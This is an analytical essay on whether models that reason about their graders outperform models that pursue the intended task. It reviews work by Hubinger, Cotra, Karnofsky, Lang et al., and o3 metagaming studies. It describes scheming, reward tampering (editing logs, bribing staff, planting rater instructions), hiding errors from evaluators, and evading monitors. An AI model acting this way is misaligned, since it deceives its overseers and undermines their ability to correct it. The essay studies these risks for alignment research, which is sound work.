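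### Unclear instructions

A direct pursuer also has to guess. In the rounding task, for example, rounding a refund of −2.50 "up" could mean rounding towards larger numbers or away from zero. If the grading is sound, the tests check for what the developers meant, and both models can use the same evidence to work that out.

Sometimes it is easier to work out what the grader will reward than what the user wants. A user who asks for a clearer summary may not have an exact version in mind. But if a reward model scores the summary, some version will score highest, so the training-gamer has a definite target even if it has little information about it.

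The earlier formula assumed that both models always know the intended answer. Suppose instead that each finds it with probability c, that mistakes about the instructions are unrelated to suspicions about the tests, and that a misreading never happens to match a wrong stored answer. The gap between the training-gamer and the direct pursuer becomes

εd − (1 − ε)cδ

The loss is smaller because a false suspicion does no harm on a task that the training-gamer would have misread anyway. In the closest case in the table, with 40 flawed tasks in 1,000, a false suspicion rate of 2% and a detection rate of 50%, setting c to 90% reduces the loss from 19.2 to 17.3 and increases the training-gamer's lead from 0.8 to 2.7. But a model that misreads instructions would probably also be worse at finding the wrong stored answers. If the detection rate also falls by a tenth, to 45%, the lead is only 0.7.

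Unclear instructions therefore make the direct pursuer's job harder without removing the training-gamer's extra step.

### Differences too small for training to notice

Carlsmith doubts that training would be sensitive to differences as small as the ones he estimates. Using 0.1% less compute affects the outcome only if training optimises very hard. Other choices, such as how much space a model has to write out its reasoning or when developers stop training, could easily matter more. His best guess is still that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal, but he doesn't find any of these arguments very strong.

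Some of the costs are large enough to matter despite this objection. A steady gap in reward grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while the effect of chance grows only with the square root of that number. With the hypothetical numbers in the table, the lead of 0.8 units per 1,000 tasks would take about 60,000 tasks to match the typical effect of chance, while the deficit of 14.8 units would take a little over 100. In training, chance could therefore hide the cost of a slight slowdown from thinking about the grader, but not the cost of frequent false suspicions on mostly sound tasks.

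## The case that knowledge of the training process removes the disadvantage

Training-gamers lose reward mainly by acting on false suspicions, and one that knew enough about its training would rarely do so. Language models begin reinforcement learning with a lot of relevant knowledge, because they have read much of what people write about training them. Some also argue that a training-gamer uses new knowledge faster than other models do, and that training can correct its mistakes without making it any less of a training-gamer.

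### What a model can know about its grader

A model may know that developers grade models, how graders usually work, and what its own grader gets wrong. It can learn the first two from pretraining text, which includes papers on reinforcement learning, guides to writing unit tests and complaints about faulty coding benchmarks. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that a language model must learn how machine learning works to predict papers about it.

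Hubinger thought the language models of the time still lacked situational awareness, because they didn't apply these facts to themselves. He expected it to appear early in models trained to act in the world, since an agent can't plan well without knowing what it is. The o3 checkpoints that raised the possibility of hidden tests suggest that at least some later models have situational awareness.

Pretraining data is much less likely to include the errors of a particular grader. A model could read about them there if its developers had published a description of the grader before collecting the data. It could also find them in its environment, as when a late o3 checkpoint described by Højmark and colleagues saw metadata showing that the grader rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Otherwise, the model can learn about them only through experience in training.

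General knowledge about graders is enough for a calibrated training-gamer to tie with the direct pursuer, as in the earlier example without clues, but it can also mislead. In the version with clues, 50 prompts mentioned a reference solution in Python, and the training-gamer came out ahead because it correctly estimated a 60% chance that each of those tests was flawed. Another model might hold the same belief from reading about Python's rounding, while its own developers check those tests unusually carefully. If only 10 of the 50 tests were flawed and the other 30 of the 40 errors were elsewhere, that model would earn 930 over 1,000 tasks, against 960 for the direct pursuer. If it knew exactly which 10 tests were wrong, it would earn 970.

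### Hubinger's argument

Hubinger argues that a schemer can use what it knows about training immediately, while an aligned model often has to wait for training to change its goals.

Early in training, he supposes, a model picks up rough goals that roughly match what its developers reward. An agent that should collect gold coins might have an unreliable gold-coin detector and pursue whatever sets it off. Meanwhile, it learns about the world, including how its training works. Each improvement to the detector helps less than the last, and on hard tasks most of the early gains come from understanding the world better. The model therefore reaches a point where it knows more about what training rewards than its goals reflect. Hubinger calls this gap an "overhang". Training could close it in several ways:

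- Training could correct the goals themselves until they match the objective exactly. This takes many small corrections, each worth less than the one before.
- Training could replace the goals with a pointer, an instruction to pursue whatever some part of the model's knowledge describes. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. If that turns out to be a person, learning what a mother is doesn't help, because the duckling still follows the first thing it saw. Training has to fix the pointer, and the model loses reward until it does.
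- Training could extend a rough goal into the long term, so that the model wants gold coins for ever. If the model understands its training, it will conclude that it should do whatever training rewards for now and collect coins later. The goal itself needs no further correction.

A model that takes the last route is a schemer. Its inaccurate goal doesn't lower its reward, because it chooses its actions by working out what training rewards. It acts on new information about the objective immediately. For example, a coding agent might have a pointer to the literal wording of its instructions, while its developers reward what the user meant. It would keep misreading sloppy requests until training corrected the pointer. A schemer that had read about this grading practice would follow the user's intended meaning from the start.

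Hubinger accepts that the schemer needs more computation, which makes it a little slower than an aligned model. It doesn't need to store the objective in its weights, because it can work out the objective each time in its activations, the temporary values that a model computes as it runs.

Hubinger's argument relies on the strong assumption that training is so varied and demanding that a model can do well only if it fully understands the objective. In the coin example, developers would keep moving the coin until the agent could no longer succeed just by heading for the edge of the screen. A schemer would then have no disadvantage in working out what training rewards, because every successful model would already know. Real training may not teach a model that much, and a typing mistake in one stored answer would be especially hard for it to learn about. The argument is therefore better evidence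 that a schemer would use its knowledge well than that it would have the knowledge.

A further objection is that a schemer also has to pick out, from everything it knows, the part that describes what training rewards. If its reasoning can do this reliably, training might be able to give an aligned model a pointer to the same part. Hubinger's case depends on the schemer's reasoning finding that part more easily than training can build a pointer to it.

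Terminal training-gamers fit the argument less well. When an audience member asked whether the reward signal might be easy to point to, Hubinger replied that the term could mean several things, such as the output of a mathematical function or the value stored in a computer's transistors. He thought a model was unlikely to care about any of them literally, partly because they are complicated to specify in terms of the agent's surroundings. Training would have to give a terminal training-gamer an accurate pointer to reward. Once it had one, it could use new information about the grader as quickly as a schemer could.

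### Thinking about the grader only when it helps

The extra computation is a smaller problem if the model doesn't have to reason about reward on every task. Redwood Research considers a model that seeks the highest "return" on each action, meaning the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards usually counting for less. Even this model wouldn't need to reason explicitly about return each time, because it could "cache" most of the reasoning by reusing conclusions that it or its training had already reached. Redwood Research finds this somewhat less plausible if each action is a single token (a word or part of a word), because a model can do little computation per token.

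A training-gaming coding agent could divide its work in a similar way. Its goal would be a high score, but it would mostly work by habit, reading the instructions, writing the function and testing it on unusual amounts. It would reason about the grader only when it noticed something odd, like a visible test that contradicted the instructions. Training could teach it when to do this, because reasoning about the grader at the wrong moments wastes steps and missing a clue can lose reward.

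This would greatly reduce k, the average reward that a training-gamer loses by reasoning. In the closest case in the earlier table, losing 0.001 units on every task eliminated the training-gamer's lead of 0.8 units. If it lost that much on only 50 of the 1,000 tasks, it would lose 0.05 units in total and stay 0.75 ahead. This assumes that noticing the clues barely reduces its reward.

Time pressure would encourage this division of work. Hubinger guesses that if a model writes out its reasoning and training favours short answers, it will take the shortest route on each input. It would then skip the schemer's extra reasoning on easy inputs but might still do it on hard ones, where it has to think at length anyway.

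Hubinger also doubts that developers could get rid of schemers by strongly favouring fast models. He cites an experiment with translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest models that fitted the training data almost perfectly did worst on new text. He infers that a strong preference for little computation makes models generalise badly. But model size is only a rough stand-in for how much a model reasons on a task, so the experiment is weak evidence about a penalty on long reasoning.

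Caching could turn a schemer into a model that simply seeks reward. Redwood Research points out that a schemer must keep some version of the thought that reward is worth seeking only while it serves a long-term goal. If that thought never changes what the model does in training, it may disappear. The score would stay the same, but the change would matter a great deal to a developer worried about what the model does later.

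### Why training might strengthen reasoning about graders

Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that let people in an experiment guess its purpose and behave to match, consciously or not. A volunteer who guesses that a study is about generosity may give away more money than usual. The volunteer needs only some idea of how psychology experiments work, not a hidden plan.

A language model could start training-gaming without any goal concerning reward. By the time reinforcement learning begins, it has read about reward models and safety tests, and some prompts resemble the ones it has read about. On some attempts it will therefore reason about what the task is testing, and when this reasoning leads to a higher score, training makes it more common. If training-gaming begins this way, the reasoning should appear mostly where a prompt contains cues about evaluation, whereas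 a schemer would have its goal even without them.

The argument holds only if the reasoning raises the score on average. It does if it helps the model find flaws more than it creates false suspicions, the same condition as in the earlier formula. The reasoning could also help on sound tasks, because a model that asks what the hidden tests check might remember to handle an empty list or a negative refund, which its developers wanted anyway.

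OpenAI found that such reasoning became more common during o3's capabilities training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming more broadly also rose on tests of difficult engineering work. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in some tests metagaming rose while reasoning length stayed about the same.

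If reasoning about graders had greatly reduced reward, training should have made it rarer. It became more common instead, which is evidence against a large disadvantage, at least in this training run. The reasoning may not have earned extra reward itself, since it could be a by-product of some other habit that did. OpenAI also saw very little successful reward hacking in the training environments over the same period, so the model probably wasn't gaining much by exploiting flawed graders.

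### Learning a grader's errors from experience

A training-gamer that starts with only general knowledge may still learn its grader's errors from the rewards it gets. Work on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI models, provides a formal analogue. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game between an evaluator, who runs a benchmark, and a developer, who trains a model to score well on it. The players are organisations, but the developer faces much the same problem as a training-gamer, since it wants a high score and has to guess what the test contains.

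An evaluator wants a model to do well on all the tasks that matter to society but knows only some of them. If it publishes a fixed list, the developer does best by training only for that list. If it keeps the list private and scores the model on one task drawn at random, the developer does best by preparing for every task it thinks might come up, in proportion to how likely each one seems. When the developer's expectations match what matters to society, it trains for the right things even though it cares only about the score. Similarly, a training-gamer that can't tell which tests are wrong does best by following the instructions.

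The secret leaks out if the game is repeated. Suppose the evaluator reveals k tasks in each round (a different k from the reasoning cost above). After t rounds, the developer has seen kt tasks and can train for the kind of task this evaluator tends to choose. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss in that round is at most

4B × kt/(kt + N)

where N is the number of tasks that matter and B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. The proof assumes that the developer knows all N tasks and starts with correct beliefs about their importance. The fraction measures how far the developer's beliefs have shifted from that starting point towards what it has seen, with the starting beliefs counting as much as N observations.

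With 400 tasks and four revealed per round, the fraction is about 9% after ten rounds, so the loss is at most 0.36B and may be much smaller. The loss can never exceed B, so the formula stops being informative once the developer has seen a third as many tasks as there are in total, which happens here after 33 rounds.

Truong and colleagues also simulated the game with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test for language models. The tasks drew on eight skills, and the evaluator knew only about tasks that used four of them. The loss kept growing over 200 rounds, and grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. When the evaluator kept finding and filling gaps in its coverage, the loss rose at first and then fell.

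By analogy, a training-gamer could learn a grader's errors quickly if the errors follow a pattern, and developers could slow this learning by varying their graders or fixing errors. Fixing errors could also make the model's knowledge lower its score. Suppose that 30 of the 50 tasks with a Python clue were flawed, and the developers repaired all but 5. A training-gamer that still imitates Python's rounding scores 5 out of 50, while the direct pursuer scores 45.

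The analogy is limited because the developer in the game sees the tasks, remembers them and deliberately chooses what to train for. A language model usually carries no memory from one training task to the next, and it may never see its score. It can learn about the grader only through changes to its weights, and those changes could also affect its goals or how much it reasons about graders.

### What a penalty changes

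When a training-gamer acts on a false suspicion and scores 0, training could make it less suspicious, less inclined to think about graders, or less interested in reward. If training only makes it less suspicious, its disadvantage shrinks as training goes on, and it becomes a better-informed training-gamer.

A model could correct this kind of mistake after losing little reward. Suppose its 60% estimate for the Python tasks carries as much weight as ten past tasks, six of them flawed. If the next three tasks are sound, the estimate falls to 6 out of 13, or 46%, and the model goes back to following the instructions, having lost three units of reward. Real training doesn't involve a tally like this, but it does make unsuccessful attempts less likely.

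OpenAI argues that a model may find it easier to slightly adjust its expectation of what a task rewards than to start acting on the motives its developers intended. Hubinger similarly expects that if developers catch a schemer misbehaving in a staged escape opportunity and train against that behavior, it will keep its goal and become "a little more paranoid" about such opportunities, because becoming more cautious is a much smaller change than replacing everything that makes it deceptive.

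Redwood Research applies this to what it calls honest tests. In these tests, developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own weights and training in an isolated environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. If they train against this behavior, a reward-seeking model may learn to disbelieve the offer.

Højmark and colleagues argue that this matters beyond the score, because if training changes only a model's beliefs about what is rewarded in particular settings, its good behaviour may not carry over to others. As preliminary support, they cite an earlier experiment in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. They also point out that any model can misunderstand its target, so the further training that corrects a training-gamer's beliefs also helps a model that pursues the target directly. The training-gamer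 closes the performance gap only if its extra mistakes disappear faster.

OpenAI's comparison of o3 before and after safety training gives mixed evidence. In a coding task with no honest solution, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. In a test about falsifying records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing its reasoning down. In a test that gave the model an incentive to underperform on purpose, metagaming and misaligned actions both increased. The metagaming figures measure how often the model wrote about graders, so they can't show whether its goals changed.

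The way reinforcement learning compares attempts gives some reason to expect either result. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the sound version of the rounding task, thinks about the tests in all of them, and fails two by imitating Python. The successful attempts then contain the same kind of reasoning as the failures. The comparison therefore favours the attempts with the right belief, and training should do little to weaken the reasoning or the desire for reward behind it.

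Now suppose the model thinks about the tests in only four of the eight attempts and imitates Python in two of those four. All four attempts without this reasoning succeed, but only two of the four with it do, so training now discourages the reasoning as well as the wrong guess. On the flawed version, only the two imitations succeed, so training encourages both the reasoning and the imitation. Training is therefore most able to correct a training-gamer's strategy early on, when the model still often attempts the task without thinking about the tests.

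Even a habit that appears in every attempt might not be safe, because the same weights can affect both beliefs and goals. Some changes of goal may also be small. For example, a model whose goal is reward for all its copies may need only a slightly narrower idea of which copies count as itself for its goal to become reward on the current episode. Replacing the goal of reward with the goal of rounding invoices correctly would probably be a larger change, and no experiment described here has measured how often a penalty causes it.

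## The case that flawed feedback gives training-gamers the advantage

A training-gamer can get more reward than a direct pursuer only where the grading is flawed, and some researchers expect ordinary training to contain enough flaws that training-gaming gets the most reward overall.

### Cotra's argument

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a powerful model called Alex on a wide range of tasks. People score much of Alex's work, and automatic measures such as game scores are used to score some of the rest. Magma takes only the most obvious safety measures. Alex can do scientific research on its own and understands its training in detail, much as an English student may know how a professor's politics affect essay grades.

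The argument has five steps:

1. Human raters make systematic mistakes. They hold some false beliefs, respond to charm, and underrate the risk of rare disasters.
2. Where raters are mistaken, honest work scores lower than work fitted to the mistake. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more by hiding any evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun.
3. Alex understands people well enough to notice many of these cases.
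4. Training favours whatever scores highest, so it pushes Alex to play to the raters in these cases and to do good work elsewhere.
5. Ordinary safety measures change which answers score highest, but Alex still gains by looking for them. If Magma hires more thoughtful raters, Alex can learn their weaknesses. If Magma sets traps, Alex can estimate how likely a given opportunity is to be one.

Cotra concludes that honesty could do as well as playing the training game only if training contained no situation in which Alex could realise that dishonesty would earn more reward. Even then, she suspects training would be more likely to produce the training-gamer.

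In the earlier formula, this assumes that the false suspicion rate (δ) and the performance lost to reasoning (k) are close to zero. The gap is then roughly εd, so a few flawed tasks are enough to put the training-gamer ahead. The conclusion depends heavily on how capable and well informed Alex is, and it's weaker for a model that often misjudges its raters.

In separate *Appendices*, Cotra considers whether training might favour honesty because lying takes more effort. She thinks the extra effort could decide the outcome if honesty earned almost as much reward as lying, but she expects honesty to earn significantly less because people have large blind spots. She compares Alex to undercover agents, who lie despite the difficulty because their lives depend on it.

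### Security holes

Alex could also gain reward by interfering with the scoring system. Cotra's appendices describe several ways:

- It could edit the logs that raters read, for example by correcting its wrong predictions after the event.
- It could write output that looks like routine instructions telling raters to enter a "thumbs up".
- It could change the rating software so that a "thumbs down" counts as a "thumbs up".
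- It could bribe an employee to alter its rewards.

Using security holes to alter scores could work even where the grading is sound. A coding agent gains nothing by altering the score of a correct rounding function, which already gets 1, but it can raise a failing function's score from 0 to 1. Security holes therefore help most on tasks the model can't do, whereas a wrong stored answer helps only a model that knows or guesses that answer.

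Cotra considers this part of her argument more speculative. Opportunities for tampering may be rare, and people who discovered it would probably penalize it heavily. Earning reward in more ordinary ways might also be easier. But she points out that a single successful attempt would earn reward, so training would strengthen whatever led the model to try it.

### Labelling errors and perfect labels

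Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Cotra's, makes a shorter version of the argument in *3 levels of threat obfuscation*. He argues that labelling errors directly favour the training game over the behaviour developers intended. Even with perfect labels, he sees no particular reason to think that training would disfavour it. If anything, he finds doing whatever gets treated as intended behaviour a vaguely simpler goal than doing what was intended.

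Karnofsky's claim about perfect labels is hard to reconcile with the formula unless the model is very well calibrated, because when the grading has no flaws, any false suspicion or reasoning that lowers its reward puts the training-gamer behind. A simpler goal could make up for this if training favours simplicity for its own sake, but he offers this only as an intuition and calls his discussion "pretty superficial".

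His claim about labelling errors needs a qualification too, because a training-gamer benefits only from errors that it can predict.

### Random and predictable errors

Suppose an engineer types in the stored answers for 1,000 coding tasks and makes 40 random typos. On one task, the stored answer for 2.50 is 33 instead of 3. A training-gamer could gain from this only by guessing both that the stored answer is wrong and that it is 33. It can't do either, so its best choice is to follow the instructions, which earns it 960, the same score as the direct pursuer. If it departs from the instructions on 2% of the 960 tasks with correct answers, it scores about 941.

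Now suppose the engineer makes no slips but uses Python's built-in rounding function, and 50 of the tasks involve rounding halves. The engineer happens to correct the stored answers on 10 of these, leaving 40 flawed. A training-gamer that expects Python's rounding imitates it on all 50. Compared with the direct pursuer, which still scores 960, it gains 40 units and loses 10, so it scores 990.

The feedback error rate is 4% in both cases, but the training-gamer gains nothing in one and 30 units in the other. Raters' biases are more like the Python errors, since they recur across tasks and people have written about them at length. The human simulator discussed earlier benefits from wrong labels for the same reason.

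Whether an error is predictable also depends on what the model can see. Some researchers hope that using a wide variety of raters would make their errors "cancel out". Cotra accepts in the appendices that this could help, because a model that can't tell whether a conservative or a liberal will judge its answer may often act less manipulatively. In the coding example, the developers could divide the 50 tasks among engineers with different habits, so that only 20 had Python's answers. If the prompts didn't show which 20, the training-gamer would do best to follow the instructions on all of them.

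The model might pick up clues about who will judge it, and flattery works on most people. Cotra also thinks that training on a variety of tasks could backfire. Simple habits can be enough for a model to do well on a narrow range of tasks, but on a wide range of tricky ones, asking how to get the most reward in each case probably works better.

### When evaluators see only part of the work

Raters who reason without mistakes can still give flawed feedback if they can't see everything the model did. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people typically compare two attempts and choose the one they think is better, and developers train a reward model on these choices.

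*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when the evaluator sees only a partial record of an attempt, such as a log. The evaluator infers what happened and tends to choose the attempt that seems more valuable on that basis. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it trains the AI to maximise the value the evaluator believes an attempt has, which may differ from its true value.

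In one example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, software that lets programs use a graphics card for general computing. The CUDA installation may fail, and the agent can either leave the error messages in the log or add a short command that discards them. If it discards them, the evaluator sees only that the drivers installed successfully and has to guess whether CUDA failed or the agent never tried to install it.

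Installing the drivers is worth 1 and installing CUDA is worth 10, while a failed installation costs 5. Hiding the failure costs a further r, because the user dislikes it. Let s be the evaluator's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log shows only the drivers. They then value that log at

(1 − s) × 1 + s × (−4 − r) = 1 − s(5 + r)

A visible failure is worth −4, so hiding it looks better whenever

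s < 5/(5 + r)

If r is 5, hiding pays unless the evaluator is at least 50% sure that such a log conceals a failure. With a suspicion of 20%, the values are:

| What happened | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −9 | −1 |
| Agent stopped after the drivers | 1 | −1 |

If the installation works half the time, an agent that leaves errors visible is worth 3.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. An agent that hides them is worth only 1, but the evaluator values it at 5, so RLHF trains the agent to hide errors. When Lang and colleagues simulated the example, the agent switched strategies exactly where the formula predicts.

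Greater suspicion doesn't always fix the problem. Suppose the installation works only 20% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. An evaluator who is 60% suspicious values the resulting log at −5. A visible attempt is worth −1 on average, so RLHF trains the agent to make a bad attempt to show that it isn't hiding anything. A direct pursuer loses reward with either kind of evaluator, because it reports its failures to a trusting one and stops when it should with a suspicious one.

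Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases where the same events always produce the same record. When RLHF and the true values favour different behaviour, the behaviour RLHF favours must, compared with the best behaviour, make the evaluator overestimate the results by more ("deceptive inflation"), give up true value to keep the evaluator from underestimating them ("overjustification"), or both.

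The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and an evaluator who doesn't know how the agent behaves. An ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact strategy would value that strategy correctly on average. The theorem also describes the behaviour that gets the most reward, but it doesn't show that a model must think about the evaluator to find that behaviour.

### Habits that fit the error

In the interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the study, stresses to Daniel Filan that its definition of deception doesn't require the agent to model the evaluator's mind. He compares the agent to a child who sweeps dirt under the couch when told to clean the house. The agent can learn to do the equivalent through trial and error.

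A direct pursuer may not remain one, which weakens the case for a training-gaming advantage. If hiding errors earns more reward, training can turn the direct pursuer into a model that hides errors out of habit. On the rounding tasks, a model that habitually used Python's rounding function whenever halves were involved would score 990, the same as the training-gamer that expects Python's answers.

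Habits can be complicated. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Steven Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system that can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. He uses it to argue that an AI could easily learn to break rules only when nobody will catch it. But the example also suggests that an AI could learn to fit many grading errors without thinking about graders.

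The objection is strongest when an error is common and easy to recognise, and accommodating it has little downside. The CUDA example meets all these conditions, since hiding error messages makes no difference when the installation works. Habits work less well when the error depends on who is judging or doesn't recur.

### Repairing errors

Developers can also remove the errors. Once somebody notices that Python produced the stored answers, they can easily regenerate them, and the training-gamer's knowledge of the error no longer helps it. Every repair makes it harder for the training-gamer's gains from such errors to offset its losses elsewhere.

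The remaining errors are the ones developers find hardest to spot. If the model finds them equally hard, its detection rate falls along with the error rate. In the earlier table, the training-gamer's deficit with only 10 flawed tasks would grow from 14.8 to 17.8 if the detection rate also fell from 50% to 20%.

Cotra's appendices suggest why a very capable model might escape this decline. Suppose 6th graders judge how honestly the model treats 3rd graders, 9th graders judge how it treats 6th graders, and so on. The model may learn that a better-informed person always judges it. But developers eventually run out of better-informed people, so the model can act as if the best available evaluators judge everything and exploit only the mistakes they share. If the model knows things that no human knows, it could find errors that developers would not repair.

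Byrnes similarly distinguishes obvious misbehaviour, which companies have strong incentives to fix, from behaviour subtle enough to go unnoticed. He grants that AI assistants could help monitor a model as it improves, but thinks they would never catch everything. These arguments are about future systems, and they include no measurements of how many exploitable errors remain after ordinary fixes.

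Correcting for what evaluators can't see is harder than correcting a stored answer. Lang and colleagues show that enough comparisons would still reveal the true values if evaluators' view is only noisy and they reason about the noise correctly. But a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases. In four toy cases where standard RLHF chose badly, Lang and colleagues tested a version that accounts for the evaluator's limited view. It found the best behaviour in three, though they acknowledge that one of these was luck. The method also requires developers to know what evaluators believe.

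### Penalising detected gaming

Developers can instead make gaming costly. Suppose a training-gamer knows that a stored answer is wrong, so that following the instructions would score 0. If it gives the stored answer, it scores 1 when nobody notices and loses F units when a monitor catches it. Gaming pays on average only if the chance of detection is below

1/(1 + F)

With a penalty of 9 units, the training-gamer should follow the instructions unless the chance of detection is below 10%. Penalties can therefore remove most of the advantage of a training-gamer that estimates the risk accurately.

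A training-gamer that misjudges the monitor can fall behind a direct pursuer. If it games 20 flawed tasks and the monitor catches it on 3, it gains 17 units and loses 27, for a net loss of 10. The direct pursuer scores 0 on all 20 tasks.

Byrnes doubts that penalties would keep working, because in training, penalizing lying is indistinguishable from penalizing getting caught lying. Monitors miss some violations, so training more consistently rewards following the rules except when the model can get away with breaking them than it rewards always following them. He compares a model that falls for a staged opportunity with a prisoner who gets caught escaping a few times and becomes more careful, but would still leave if a riot left the front door open.

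Traps can still deter a model that can't tell them from real opportunities. Cotra expects them to prevent some fraud and hacking that the model could have got away with. They would fail when a model finds a security flaw that it is confident no human knows about, since humans couldn't have set up that opportunity as a trap.

Late penalties may also teach a model to look further ahead. Karnofsky worries about developers who discover misbehaviour through audits or news stories and then train against it long afterwards. Such training could teach a model to anticipate audits and avoid or manipulate them. A terminal training-gamer could then start planning over much longer periods, like a schemer.

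Redwood Research suggests preparing for the possibility that repairs and penalties fall short. *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* accepts that flawed training may select for misaligned motivations. It proposes that developers try to steer a model that learns to exploit its graders toward a harmless form of reward-seeking instead of a desire for long-term power. Exploiting flawed feedback could still earn more reward than direct pursuit under this plan, but the model that did so should be less dangerous.

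## How often models misjudge what is rewarded

A training-gamer loses reward mainly when it misjudges a sound grader, and no study described here measures how often that happens in training. The closest evidence is the written reasoning of real models, which contains many guesses about graders and some clear mistakes. Most of this evidence comes from a single training run of OpenAI's o3.

### What the o3 study measured

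*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a study by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that o3 reasoned about graders more and more during part of its capabilities training, before any safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya gave successive checkpoints a set of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model misbehaves when it has a reason to, and a set of hard engineering tasks. A language model then read the checkpoints' written reasoning and flagged the samples that contained metagaming.

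They looked most closely at five alignment evaluations:

- A survey asks the model privately about possible upgrades, then asks for a copy of its answers for a safety board that will refuse upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking.
- A question-and-answer test tells the model that a high score will have an unwelcome result, such as developers removing the abilities it has shown.
- A coding task has no solution, and the model can admit this or claim to have finished.
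- An agent records values above a permitted limit and has a reason to falsify the log.
- A repeated prisoner's dilemma gives the model a chance to raise its score by deceiving the other player.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya chose these five for technical reasons, so the average across them doesn't estimate how a model behaves in general.

As training went on, the model considered a wider range of things that a test might reward, and it searched its working environment for a grader more often. It also increasingly used its own terms, such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", for whatever was scoring or overseeing it. The researchers noticed this vocabulary only after a lot of manual reading.

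Metagaming rose steadily in the log test, but the model's reasoning did not get longer, so reasoning about the grader must have replaced other reasoning. The study doesn't show whether the model needed the reasoning that was replaced.

How much the model reasoned about being evaluated also depended on the incentives. In one version of the question-and-answer test, a high score would block the model's deployment, and in another a low score would. Both versions told the model it was being evaluated, but this reasoning increased significantly only in the version that gave it a reason to do badly.

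The model reasoned more over this period, but it did not get significantly better at telling real conversations from evaluations when researchers asked it to afterwards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that it may have become more inclined to think about evaluations without getting better at recognising them. Recognising an evaluation means judging whether a grader is likely to be present, not what the grader rewards.

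Other models have shown similar reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, reports that awareness of graders increased during training, varied between groups of coding environments and was lower in deployment.

### Mistakes about the grader

A model may recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the grader rewards obedience, and act on that belief, as in the earlier example. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use this case to explain that metagaming includes wrong beliefs, but they don't say how often such mistakes occur.

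Their most detailed example of a wrong answer comes from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what language models know about themselves and their circumstances. A late o3 checkpoint saw an ordinary benchmark question and had to say whether it was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The model reasoned at length about who had written the question and what they would count as correct, tried to remember the dataset, and answered incorrectly.

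A critic on LessWrong argued that the question was at fault because anyone can run benchmark questions on a model, so the text doesn't reveal whether developers are involved. The critic had to look up the dataset's paper to work out the official answer. The objection is reasonable. A direct pursuer would also have had to guess what the writer meant, and could easily have guessed wrong.

Some mistakes probably wouldn't reduce reward. METR, which tests AI capabilities, found that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was in an evaluation but credited the test to another organisation, such as Redwood Research. The o3 checkpoint also used "Redwood" for almost anything connected with AI safety or evaluation, and mentioned it more often than OpenAI. This may be a quirk of vocabulary rather than a false belief. But even a false belief about who wrote the test wouldn't reduce the reward of a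 training-gamer that knows what the grader rewards.

Models also occasionally reason about graders when they are talking to real users. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. Different models produced the two samples, so the rates aren't comparable. The model did not show that it knew it was in deployment in any of the confirmed cases.

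A model can also misjudge what is rewarded after working it out correctly. Schoen has seen models occasionally conclude that a grader rewards breaking an explicit rule, even when this makes no sense and they have already correctly described the task and how it will be graded. Better information wouldn't prevent this kind of error, because the model already had the information it needed.

### A hint that contradicts the instructions

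In alignment evaluations, a model may be uncertain both whether the situation is real and what the grader rewards. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test designed to avoid the first uncertainty. The user asks the model for a number, and a stray field in the prompt indicates that odd numbers will earn reward, contrary to the user's instruction. The paper compares how often an early o3 checkpoint, a late one and the released o3 followed the hint.

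The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the other two checkpoints across many wordings of the instruction, although the wording had a large effect. The model ignored the hint when the field had a name like "cost" or "loss", and it grew more responsive to "score" and "grade" over training, so it wasn't just responding to any conspicuous clue.

The late checkpoint could also use hints that were very hard to read. The researchers wrote one in Brainfuck, a notoriously difficult programming language, and the model decoded it entirely in its written reasoning before acting on it. A model this persistent might detect a large share of flawed tasks, but the decoding would also take time and compute.

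The researchers then tried to discourage the behaviour by telling the model, more and more emphatically, that they didn't want it to follow the hint, and in some versions that doing so would be misaligned. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed it. They also added a line giving the percentage of responses that would be checked for compliance with the user's instructions. This had some effect, but the model sometimes followed the hint even when a check was almost certain.

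By the earlier formula for penalties, following the hint with a 95% chance of detection raises the expected reward only if the penalty is less than about a twentieth of the reward. There was no penalty in the line about checks, so the model may have assumed there was none.

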